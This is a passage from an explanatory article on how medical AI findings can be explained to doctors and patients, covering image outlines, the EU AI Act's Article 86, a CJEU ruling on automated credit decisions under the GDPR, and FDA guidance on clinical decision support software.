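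For a doctor, a rough outline in the right place may be enough. If the software reports a nodule in the right lung and the outlined area contains no nodule, the doctor can dismiss the report. If there is a nodule, the doctor can act on it, and it hardly matters how the network found it. The outline therefore has a major advantage over an explanation of the network's reasoning, which the doctor usually cannot check.

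However, an outline can't show what the network missed, and it may draw attention away from the rest of the scan. It also doesn't prove that the finding influenced a separate risk score. Outlines work much better for findings like a nodule, which a doctor can look for on the scan, than for forecasts like patient A's flag. The doctor can check A's breathing rate and blood tests, but not the predicted decline, because it hasn't happened yet.

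### What European law requires

Patients have their own interest in an explanation, especially if they want to dispute a decision. In the EU, the most specific right is in the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, in *Article 86*, gives the current text. A person can ask the organisation using an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only under certain conditions:

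- The organisation based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, other than those in point 2 of the list.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way, and the person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law already provides the same right.

It is hard to determine when the right in Article 86 took effect. The Act applies in general from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). In July 2026, the EU amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union. The signed text (Council of the European Union, 2026) postpones the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product-safety laws, but does not change Article 86.

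Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for classifying a system as high-risk have been postponed, so a hospital might argue that its right to an explanation has no practical effect until December 2027. Older systems may also be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A court would have to settle these points.

It is also doubtful that Article 86 covers A's alarm. National Law Review places medical devices in the product-safety group, which is separate from Annex III. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so an alarm used to decide who is seen first in an emergency department might qualify. An alarm on a general ward seems less likely to qualify, though this too is an inference from the categories.

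A second right comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a ruling on this right in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the explanation must let the person understand which of their personal data were used in the decision and how, and that handing over an algorithm isn't enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must give them to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

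The court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. For A, this might mean explaining that the alarm would have stayed silent at a breathing rate of 16. The ruling is about automated decisions, so it may not apply if the doctor makes an independent decision after seeing the alarm. It would be more likely to apply if staff simply followed the alarm.

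Neither the Act's text nor the court's press release mentions maps, so we can only infer whether a map would satisfy either requirement. A map on its own would probably fall short of the court's standard, because A can't learn from the position of a dot which data the model used or how it used them. Under Article 86, the hospital might not have to describe the network's activations. It could instead explain that the alarm prompted a review, what the doctor found and why the doctor then changed the treatment.

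### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, sets out which software the agency doesn't count as a device. The guidance isn't binding and gives patients no right to an explanation, but it describes what a clinician should be able to review.

To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without dictating it. The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

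A's alarm would almost certainly count as a device, with or without a map. The FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. The agency reasons that people in urgent situations don't have time to review the basis of a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated suggestion. Software that analyses scans is also a device, however well its output is explained.

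For less urgent software that works from ordinary records, the FDA recommends describing the following in plain language:

- the intended patients and users
- the data that the software needs
- how the developers built and tested it, including who was in the data and how well it performed
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data

Most of this is evidence about validation, which is closer to what London and Ghassemi ask for than an account of the network's internals would be. The FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software's logic applied to the patient, using information whose meaning they already know. The axes of a t-SNE map have no such meaning, so a map would probably do little to meet the fourth criterion. A note that A's latest lactate result was missing would be more useful.
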